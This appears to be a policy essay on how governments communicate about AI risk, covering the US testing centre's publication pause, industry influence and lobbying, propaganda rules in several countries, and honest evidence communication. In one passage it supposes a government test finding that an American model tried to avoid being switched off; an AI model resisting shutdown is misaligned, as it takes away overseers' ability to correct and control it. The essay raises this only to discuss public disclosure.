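Officials can warn people without claiming certainty, so fear of false alarms is not a good reason to stay silent. In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to use forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference to their decisions, but people decided better when the forecasts included the probability of freezing. An official could likewise say that some leading researchers put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more and that others think it tiny. A year without a takeover would not disprove that statement.

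### Testers with bad news

A government that has told the public not to worry about AI will find it awkward if its own testers then publish a worrying result. The US government's main AI testing unit, which is part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious place to look for this conflict.

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that others had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre kept testing models and published some of its findings, including security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

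In June 2026 officials told CAISI, the US government's AI-testing centre, to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, said that the pause would last while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, and that the centre would probably keep testing models internally. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). ABC News reported that it still had not done so by November. It also had no permanent head, and two former officials said that the White House had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Its name had changed again, to include "Super Intelligence".

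The reassurance campaign cannot have caused the pause, because Trump began his "hoax" posts three months later. According to Gizmodo, officials acted amid concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This worry is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help someone do it. But the centre could publish a short summary of its findings without explaining the method.

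The posts may still make it harder for officials to end the pause. If the centre reported that an American model had tried to avoid being switched off, the finding would contradict the president. A report on flaws in a Chinese model would not, and Budd's letter praised the centre for that work. If the centre resumes publishing, people should therefore check whether it is as frank about American models as about Chinese ones.

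Other decisions also limit what the public can learn. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them. People outside the government cannot tell whether officials are withholding this material to protect secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

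Britain's government promotes AI, yet its AI Security Institute still publishes alarming results, so a government can encourage people to use AI without silencing its testers. British ministers have a much easier task, however, because they have not told the public that the gravest danger is a hoax. Some people think the American centre's new closeness to the White House might bring it more attention and money. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. More money would help the centre find problems, but the public would benefit less if it could not report them.

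### Would honest warnings cause panic?

Officials sometimes defend reassurance by saying that the truth would cause panic. Sociologists have been studying disasters since the 1950s and have found that mass panic is rare. People in danger are often frightened, but most behave sensibly and many help others. On 11 September 2001, about 99% of the people below the floors where the planes hit the World Trade Center got out alive, and survivors described orderly queues on the stairs.

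People sometimes overreact to official warnings. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the reactor to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. However, they mostly left calmly, by car, after days of contradictory statements from officials and the plant's operator. Staying with relatives for a week may be a sensible choice for a family that cannot tell whom to believe.

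In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that research on panic should cover the people in charge as well as the public. Powerful people may fear a panic that is not happening, cause one, or panic themselves. Their panic can do more harm than anyone else's because they control resources and information. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for instance, the mayor took about 1,500 police officers off search and rescue to deal with looting. Many of the most lurid reports of violence there later proved false.

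The strongest argument for official caution is the risk of a financial panic, which matters here because the administration worries that a slowdown in AI could bring down the stock market. In September 2007, customers of the British bank Northern Rock learned that it needed emergency help and queued to withdraw their money. Each of them had a good reason to hurry, even though the bank would have been safer if everyone had stayed at home. The queues continued after officials said that the bank was solvent, and shrank only after the government protected customers by guaranteeing their deposits.

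Investors might also sell AI shares if the government took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Those losses would matter, but a government that hid a danger to support share prices would keep both investors and voters from judging it. There is little sign of panic to prevent among the wider public. Many American voters already think that AI is likely to make humanity extinct, yet few rank it among their top issues.

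## How could the AI industry steer a government campaign?

A government that worries about AI share prices has a reason to calm the public even if no company asks it to. This makes industry influence hard to detect, because a ministry that wants economic growth may run the same campaign whether or not companies have steered it.

### Two kinds of capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the best-known account of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and get the state to design it for their benefit. A rule that costs each American adult a dollar a year may be worth over $200 million to a few companies, so the companies organise while the voters hardly notice. Companies can repay politicians with votes and campaign money. Stigler thought the benefits industries wanted from the state included subsidies and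 rules that keep out new competitors. A reassurance campaign works like a subsidy for AI companies, because taxpayers pay for advertising that the companies would otherwise buy.

Capture can also happen without anyone expecting a reward. The law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Kwak, who was discussing how financial regulators acted before the 2008 crisis, thought that officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official whose friends all run AI companies may sincerely believe that the public is too timid. A campaign by that official would not count as manipulation under Dowding's test, since it would give the public the same reasons that convinced the official.

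Carpenter thinks people allege capture too easily. He asks accusers to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the change. The first is hard to show for catastrophic AI risk, because experts disagree about the danger. But accusers can still use contracts, emails and dates to show whether a policy changed and who pushed for it.

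### Where a company can get in

Companies can first shape a campaign when officials choose its goal. If a ministry agrees to measure success by how many people use AI, everyone who joins the project later will work towards that number, and no company has to mislead anybody. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar goal by law.

The ministry then needs facts and people to present them. AI companies know the most about how often their systems fail, and they can choose which of this information to share. They can also lend engineers who speak well on television. If a company shares the costs, for example by donating software for a course, officials may hesitate to teach when that software is a bad choice. Companies can supply staff too, since many of the people who understand AI best have worked for a company that sells it.

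Finally, somebody has to judge whether the campaign worked. An AI company that evaluated a course it helped write would have the same conflict of interest as the evaluators of the American COVID-19 vaccine campaign.

### Britain's skills programmes

The AI industry could influence Britain's plan to train 10 million workers in AI in several of these ways. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell AI to employers, are among the companies that agreed to help. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, also co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in start-ups.

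None of this shows that the courses mislead anyone. Companies know their own products, and a government that wants more productive workers would probably choose an adoption target without any lobbying. Stronger evidence would be a lesson that officials dropped after a company objected. A simpler check is whether the course names any task for which people should not use AI.

### American officials from the industry

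David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In a September letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) complained that the White House had waived ethics rules so that he could keep investments in the industries he regulated. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, found investments in hundreds of technology, AI and cryptocurrency companies in his financial disclosure. Sacks replied that the job had lost him money because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology investments (NPR, 2025).

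Sacks may have made a real sacrifice and still had a financial stake in the investments he kept. But those investments may not explain his opinions. A career technology investor would probably favour light regulation even after selling everything, and ethics rules about money do not prevent cultural capture.

He left the post to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, according to Reuters. Almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies, and almost none were university scientists, according to Taylor (2026) in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that Trump answers his texts at any hour, according to Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI*. Kwak would expect cultural capture under these conditions, but they don't show that anyone changed the president's mind.

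There is some evidence that the AI industry may not have needed to steer Trump's campaign. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) describes a 2024 interview in which Trump said that AI was going to happen and that the United States had to take the lead over China. He made this argument before he returned to office, though he may have heard it from supporters in the industry. An administration official told Smith that Trump's interest grew when he saw that AI companies could invest many times the $5 billion or $10 billion a car company might promise.

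On that account, Trump wanted the investment and no company had to capture him. But large investments give companies power. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in the 1970s that governments give special attention to business because they depend on it for jobs and growth. If the economy depends on AI spending, the government may run a campaign that favors AI companies without their asking for it.

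### The accord and the new name

On 29 September 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", he also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on advanced models, a separate internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal duties.

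*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The optimism is Basu's interpretation, since the commitments Mascellino lists are about controls and audits. But the executives were thinking about how to reassure the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

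An industry that wanted to avoid new laws would welcome a voluntary accord praised by the president. However, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws. On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord could give the public better information if those auditors publish their findings, but if they report only to the companies, it will mainly help officials reassure the public.

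The new name seems to have come from the president rather than the companies. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that no AI company would discuss the name on the record. Some privately supported it and planned to say "SI" when dealing with the government, while others did not expect it to catch on elsewhere. One source compared it to Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives adopted.

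Huang was the keenest to say "super intelligence", correcting himself at the White House after saying "AI". Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. Companies that want government contracts, or permission to sell chips to China, have good reasons to use the president's preferred term. In this case the government may have steered the industry. But Lawler describes the name as part of a wider effort by leaders in both Washington and Silicon Valley to "shift the narrative", so the two sides at least wanted the same result.

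### What the industry spends on persuasion

AI companies and their investors also pay for their own campaigns. The largest political network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It consists of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that its other big donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried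 to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave an associated non-profit millions more that could not be spent on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. They spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence of what voters think about AI.

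Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. It argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters. The total includes Anthropic's donations, so not all of it went towards reassuring the public about AI.

Other groups try to change opinion about AI directly. Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million in cash in August and planned advertisements supporting data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The non-profit, which does not have to name its donors, has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect their details,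 or about a dollar a name. TechNet, a trade association, has a $25 million initiative to promote AI's benefits.

Some of the persuasion may be hidden. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that a marketing firm called Urban Legend had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to share mostly pro-industry articles, because their links passed through the same tracking site. Most did not disclose any payment. The inference is reasonable, but no contracts have been published, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic also shares its social media accounts with the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies. If its conclusion is right, these influencers resemble Armstrong Williams, except that the money was private, so the GAO's ruling on government propaganda would not apply.

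The group closest to a government campaign is the Innovation Council, which Trump's former deputy chief of staff, Taylor Budowich, launched to spend $100 million promoting the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). ArcaMax reported that Sacks welcomed the group and that Budowich does not plan to name its donors. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reported that Trump's allies had been annoyed that the industry's money was not going exclusively towards his agenda, which would again mean that the government's side was pressuring the industry. Much of the $100 million may never have appeared, since Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found little more than a defunct committee and an unsuccessful video.

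### What the other side spends

Groups that want stricter rules advertise too. Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, paid for an $8 million campaign called "Protect What's Human". One advertisement says that machines cannot raise children, and another praises the hands that built America. The institute's stated purpose is to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", but neither advertisement is mainly about losing control of AI. Under Dowding's test, the campaign would be a problem if the institute cared little about childhood or manual work and used them only to move people. It may well care about both. One supporter of the campaign, Megan Garcia, sued two technology companies after her son took his own life following long conversations with a chatbot.

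Humans First is a conservative group that wants the government to approve the most powerful models before release. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced it to a project of the Center for AI Safety. Its early money came from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz financed. Its current leader, Amy Kremer, says it became independent before she joined and has taken no money from Moskovitz.

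The commentator Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of hiding its origins and repackaging a regulatory programme to win over conservatives. Schachtel is also the senior policy adviser to the Innovation Council's advocacy arm, according to Model Republic, and that group hides its donors. He could still be right about the origins of Humans First, but those origins do not show that its conservative supporters are insincere. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter, including Steve Bannon, who had his own quarrel with the technology companies.

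### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks alleges that fear of AI is being promoted in an organised way. He says that wealthy donors, many of them effective altruists, pay for groups that frighten the public, and that leading AI companies encourage the fear because it will produce rules their rivals cannot meet. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

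Good theory supports the accusation against the companies, since Stigler expected established companies to want rules that keep competitors out. If every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%. Strict rules could also make it impossible to release open-source models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

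California's 2025 AI safety law, which Anthropic endorsed, is evidence against the claim that AI companies support regulation to crush small rivals. The law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company with that aim would be unlikely to support a law that mostly spares its smaller competitors. This argument is weaker for future rules, which might cover open-source models regardless of the developer's size.

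*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. A company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, and the question is fair to ask of one that warns of disaster while racing ahead. But a company that stops alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead, and competition law can make it risky for companies to agree on a slower pace.

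The accusation against donors is partly true, since Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute do fund people who warn about AI. The Washington Examiner cites an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump group, that effective altruists have spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total includes spending on left-of-centre political causes and general grants to non-profits, so it is a poor measure of spending on warnings about AI.

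In September, Sacks went further and suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who accused the company of gambling with people's lives, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026), on the conservative site PJ Media, also described the panic about AI as orchestrated. Anthropic would gain little from such an accusation. An advocacy group might have helped Coxon with publicity, but many whistleblowers get such help, and it does not make their claims false.

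### Telling the accounts apart

| Account | What would have to be true | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies steered the reassurance campaign | Officials would have told the public something else without them | Company drafts or requests that officials then adopted | Officials held the same views before the companies had access |
| Donors manufactured the fear | People would worry much less without the paid messages | Worry rising mainly where the messages ran | Similar worry among people who never saw them |
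| Leading companies warn in order to burden rivals | They expect to gain more from rules than they lose | Lobbying to extend costly duties to small developers | Support for rules that fall mainly on themselves |

The evidence so far supports a limited version of each account. Industry figures have unusual access to the president, but he was already arguing for a lead over China before he took office. Donors have helped spread warnings about AI, but their advertising cannot explain why 70% of Americans oppose data centres in their area despite heavy industry spending to persuade them otherwise. The Campaign Legal Center cites that figure from Gallup. The leading companies may gain something from regulation, but so far some have supported laws that fall mainly on themselves.

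A simple theory of capture also would not predict the September 2026 quarrel between the government and several heads of AI companies, because a government that did whatever the industry wanted would have no reason to quarrel with it. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, described Trump as heading for a fight with industry leaders as well as Congress.

The AI industry is divided, so it makes more sense to ask which part of it got its way. When Leading the Future began, its position mostly matched that of Sacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Its investors could therefore like the government campaign even as Amodei objected to it. Individual companies are divided too. Sam Altman joined the calls for a slowdown, while OpenAI's president was among the biggest donors to the network that opposes strict rules.

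Donation records cannot show whether those investors influenced the "hoax" posts or merely agreed with them. Messages between the White House and the companies in September might show this, but American freedom of information law does not cover the president's immediate staff, and their records stay closed to such requests until at least five years after the president leaves office.

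## What rules could keep a campaign honest?

The records that would show who influenced Trump's "hoax" posts may stay closed for years, so the public needs rules that work while a campaign is still running. Several countries already limit what officials may publish. One test of these limits is whether they would stop a government department from posting that AI risk is a hoax.

### The American ban on propaganda

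Since 1951, Congress has barred federal agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States not heretofore authorized by Congress". Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) explains that the GAO applies the ban to three kinds of message: purely partisan ones, ones that glorify an agency or official, and covert ones, which hide the agency's role. An official who knowingly breaks the ban could in theory go to prison for two years. The GAO has said of similar bans that no cost is too small to count, so even a retweet could be a violation.

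GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) shows how little can separate a lawful message from a covert one. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted public support for a proposed rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at once. On 29 September, 980 accounts posted, "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it". Thunderclap estimated that the message could have reached up to 1.8 million people.

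The GAO ruled that the EPA's message was covert propaganda. The 980 supporters who shared it knew that the EPA had written it, but their friends did not, and the wording suggested that it came from an ordinary supporter. The EPA had also written tweets for people to share under the hashtag #DitchtheMyth. Those tweets were lawful because each ended with the agency's Twitter handle.

EPA (2016) replied that the supporters were not mere "conduits", since they could edit or reject the message. It also argued that the GAO had contradicted its own 2009 decision about the Defense Department, which had given talking points and travel to retired officers who commented on television. The GAO had allowed this because the department did not engage the officers to deliver a particular message. That distinction leaves a large gap, because an agency promoting AI could not secretly pay commentators to read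 out a script, but it could probably fly friendly ones to a data centre, brief them and let them say what they liked.

A department that posted on its own account that AI risk is a hoax would probably not break the ban. The post would not be covert, because readers would see the department's name. It would probably not be purely partisan either, because that would require it to have no connection to official business, and AI policy is official business. In *Application of a Publicity or Propaganda Provision to an EPA Tweet* (2019), the GAO allowed a tweet boasting that "The Democrats couldn't block the confirmation" of the EPA's new deputy head, because the tweet also told the public who would help run the agency. The GAO added that agencies need not give a balanced view. None of its three categories covers a message merely because it is false.

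Trump's own posts dismissed more than the risk of AI takeover. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also called "all other things bad" about AI a hoax, which would include the cloned voices that the FBI warns about. The post closest to breaking the ban says that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If a department reposted it, the GAO might decide that it glorified an official. The ban could therefore stop a department from reposting that boast but not the claim that AI's dangers are a hoax.

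Enforcement is also weak, because the GAO reports to Congress and cannot prosecute anyone. Senators asked the GAO in November 2025 to investigate partisan messages that agencies had published around a government shutdown, according to Senator Warren's office (2025). In March 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained about an airport video that blamed a "Democrat shutdown" for long queues. The campaign group PEER thinks it "highly unlikely" that the current Justice Department would prosecute officials of its own administration.

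### Why the First Amendment does not require neutrality

The First Amendment limits what the American government may do to other people's speech, but the Supreme Court lets the government choose a point of view when it speaks for itself. In 2009 the Court ruled that a Utah city with a Ten Commandments monument in its park could refuse a monument from another religious group, because the monuments in the park were the city's own speech. In 2015 it let Texas refuse a number plate showing the Confederate flag. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in the Texas case that a city could hardly promote recycling if its letters to residents had to include a rubbish company's objections.

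Voters are supposed to be the check on government campaigns, since they can remove officials whose messages they dislike. That check works badly when a campaign changes what voters believe about a danger, as Yudof's argument about circular consent suggests.

The First Amendment does restrict government threats against speakers. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views. A president can call AI researchers conspirators, but an agency that cancelled a company's contracts because its chief executive had warned about AI could lose in court.

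### Britain, New Zealand and Germany

The Government Communication Service tells British government communicators to be objective and explanatory, "not biased or polemical", and not to attack groups that oppose a policy. A "hoax" post from a department's account would break both rules. A minister could still make the claim at a party conference, because the rules restrict what civil servants may write and publish, and the party's press office would normally issue the speech.

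The British rules are less clear about an accurate but one-sided poster. Under them, officials should not be biased in what they share with the public, but press officers should make "as positive a case as the facts warrant". A communicator who is unsure which rule applies is supposed to ask the department's director of communications, who may be running the campaign.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) provides an outside check on paid advertisements. *Why understanding the ASA Advertising Codes matters* (Scourfield, 2020) urged government communicators to learn its codes. In 2010 the ASA ruled against two government advertisements that used nursery rhymes to warn about climate change, because they presented future extreme weather as more certain than the evidence allowed. It might rule against an advertisement that called AI perfectly safe, or an AI takeover certain, for the same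 reason. It could not rule on a minister's unpaid post.

New Zealand has a stricter rule for promotion. The Public Service Commission's *Interpreting and applying the guidelines for government advertising* says that ministers may advocate policies but officials should only explain them. Official advertising can build "social license", meaning public acceptance, as a by-product but should never have that as its objective. Officials may encourage a behaviour only if people generally regard it as being in the public interest. They could therefore encourage people to wear seat belts but probably not to use AI at work, since many people doubt that it is in the public interest. A slogan such as "AI you can rely on" would also break the rules because its only purpose is to gain acceptance.

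Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1977 that the government had broken the constitution by spending public money on advertisements that praised its record before the 1976 election. Governments may explain their work, but they must show more restraint as an election approaches. In 2018 the court ruled against the minister Johanna Wanka for using her ministry's website to call for a "red card" for an opposition party, the AfD. Ministers may correct false claims about the government, but they may not use their office to retaliate against a party. An official post that accused an opposition party of stoking fear of AI would probably break this rule.

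A 2002 German ruling is more useful for challenging the word "hoax" itself. The government had published a list of wines that contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and some bottlers sued. The court upheld the list but said that official information affecting a market must be accurate and objective. Officials who publish before they are certain must have investigated carefully and must tell people what remains uncertain. An AI company that officials accused of inventing a danger might be able to rely on this ruling, but a citizen misled by the accusation probably could not.

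### Rules for the evidence

Even the stricter countries mostly let officials decide whether their own messages fit the evidence. Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) suggest a standard for that decision in *Five rules for evidence communication*. They advise communicators to inform people rather than persuade them, offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and warn people about misinformation before they encounter it.

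Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a range around a number were less sure of the number, as they should have been, but trusted its source almost as much. Vague words such as "there is some uncertainty" reduced trust more than a numerical range did. A ministry reporting expert forecasts about AI should therefore print the range. To convey the quality of the evidence, it should also say that the forecasts are judgements and that no experiment has measured the risk.

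Warning people about misinformation is the riskiest of the five rules to apply to AI. Trump's "hoax" posts also tell people in advance that someone is trying to deceive them. A ministry should issue such warnings, like rebuttals, only where the evidence is clear.

Another safeguard is to separate the people who promote a technology from the people who assess it. After the BSE disaster, Britain moved food safety from the ministry that supported farming to a new Food Standards Agency. Japan made a similar change to nuclear regulation after Fukushima. We don't know what would have happened in either country without the split, and a separate body can still come to serve the industry. But separation gives assessors a chance to publish their findings before promoters can edit them. If a government wants to keep its AI testers inside the ministry that promotes AI, it could get much of this benefit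 by giving them a legal right to publish without a minister's approval. The power to act on findings may matter too, since the good news that most reassured the students in Slovic's study was a local board that could shut the plant down.

The test for bias is whether officials saw the evidence before they chose the message. If a ministry had to publish its evidence review before signing an advertising contract, anyone could check whether they had, not only auditors. In an emergency, the ministry could publish a short summary at once and the full review within a few weeks.

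Medical trials provide some evidence that governments should state in advance which findings would end a campaign. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things about the trials changed too, but both researchers and ministries will find success more often if they can choose how to measure it after seeing the results.

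Disclosing who paid for a message doesn't make it honest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure therefore works best alongside an outside check.

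That check should include an independent evaluation of what people believe as well as what they support. Suppose an official chatbot gives wrong answers 8% of the time, and the average person guesses 14% before a campaign and 2% afterwards. Support for the chatbot will probably have risen, but the average guess is still six points off, now in the direction the ministry wanted. If the evaluation measured only support, the campaign would look successful.

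### Asking the public instead

A government may not need to persuade people. It can instead publish test results for each AI system it uses, which is cheap and lets people act on the information, as food labels did in Vermont. Few citizens will read the results, so this approach depends on journalists, unions and campaigners to find the problems.

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people, chosen at random, time to study a question and make recommendations. In 2016 and 2017, Ireland asked 99 citizens to consider its constitutional restrictions on abortion. Most of them recommended change, and 66% of voters supported repeal in a 2018 referendum. This suggests that members who had studied the question reached a conclusion most voters could accept, though it does not show that the assembly persuaded the country. Random selection also avoids the main weakness of GM Nation?, where people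 chose whether to take part. But organisers still choose which experts the members hear, and that choice matters a great deal for AI catastrophe because experts disagree so widely about it.

Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* describes a British public consultation on a single system, Magic Notes, a tool made by the company Beam that records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries. In September and October 2025, Nesta, a research foundation, brought together 137 people in 18 small groups, including 36 who were receiving social care. Over about three and a half hours, they watched videos, took a quiz, discussed the risks and voted.

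Among the 101 members of the general public, 83% felt positive about the tool and 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. But they wanted managers to make spot checks, because they feared that overworked social workers would stop correcting mistakes, and they doubted that the tool should be used in cases of abuse. Across all the groups, the share who trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58%, a net gain of about 16 people.

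There was no comparison group. Most of the information in the videos came from tests by the developer, Beam, and from surveys and interviews in its pilots. Beam also reviewed the scripts for accuracy and balance. More than 100 councils were already piloting the tool, and several groups said the public should have been consulted earlier.

Nesta's aims are mixed too. Its press release says the government's AI plan is "bound to fail unless there's public support" and presents the process as a way to help people overcome their initial concerns (Nesta). In *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, Peach regrets that AI lacks a "social license," which New Zealand's officials may not set out to build. Yet Nesta published the groups' objections and recommendations, which a ministry running a reassurance campaign would have little reason to do. The results would be more convincing if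 Beam's critics had also reviewed the scripts.

The exercise covered risks such as errors, bias and breaches of privacy, which suits a note-taking tool, but it did not cover catastrophic risks. People who deliberate about AI more broadly may want more than information. Participants in ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues* asked for public education and for independent regulators with the power to prevent misuse.

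A ministry can also use deliberation to find out what its campaign should explain. The Magic Notes groups wanted to know who checks the summaries, what happens if someone refuses consent and how social workers will use the time they save. A leaflet would do better to answer these questions than to discuss whether AI is exciting.

### One campaign before and after

Suppose a ministry has bought an AI system called Clara, which drafts decisions on housing benefit. Its first leaflet reads:

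> Meet Clara! Our tested, trusted AI gets your money to you in days, not weeks. 9 in 10 people are happy with it. Don't let the scare stories hold you back.

The ministry's files show that the "9 in 10" comes from the supplier's survey of people whose claims succeeded, and that the supplier paid half the cost of the leaflet. The files also contain a test in which auditors compared Clara's drafts of 2,000 old claims with the correct decisions. Clara did slightly better than caseworkers overall, but worse on the 200 claims from self-employed people. Under the rules above, the leaflet might become:

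> This leaflet is from the Ministry of Housing. The company that makes Clara paid half the cost. Clara is an AI system that now drafts decisions on housing benefit. A caseworker checks every draft. The average wait has fallen from 19 days to 4. Clara makes mistakes. When auditors tested it on 2,000 old claims, it got 94 in 100 right, and caseworkers got 92. Clara may be worse than caseworkers on claims from self-employed people. It got 89 in 100 of these right and caseworkers got 93, but we tested only 200, so we are not sure. You can ask a caseworker to decide your claim without Clara, and you can appeal either way. Auditors check 500 drafts every month and publish the results. If fewer than 90 in 100 are right, we will stop using Clara. These tests cover only Clara and do not show whether more powerful AI systems are safe.

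The leaflet describes the result for self-employed people as uncertain because a small test has a wide margin of error. The margin for Clara's 89% is about 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 200), or four percentage points either way. The caseworkers' figure has a similar margin, so the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. Clara's 94% on all 2,000 claims has a margin of only about one point.

The ministry should publish the auditors' test before it prints the leaflet. It should then hand out the leaflet at randomly chosen offices and pay an outside team to survey people there and at other offices. The survey should ask how often people think Clara is wrong and whether they know they can refuse it. The leaflet has worked if more people refuse Clara because they understand the test results, but the ministry should rewrite it if more people use Clara because they believe it never makes mistakes.
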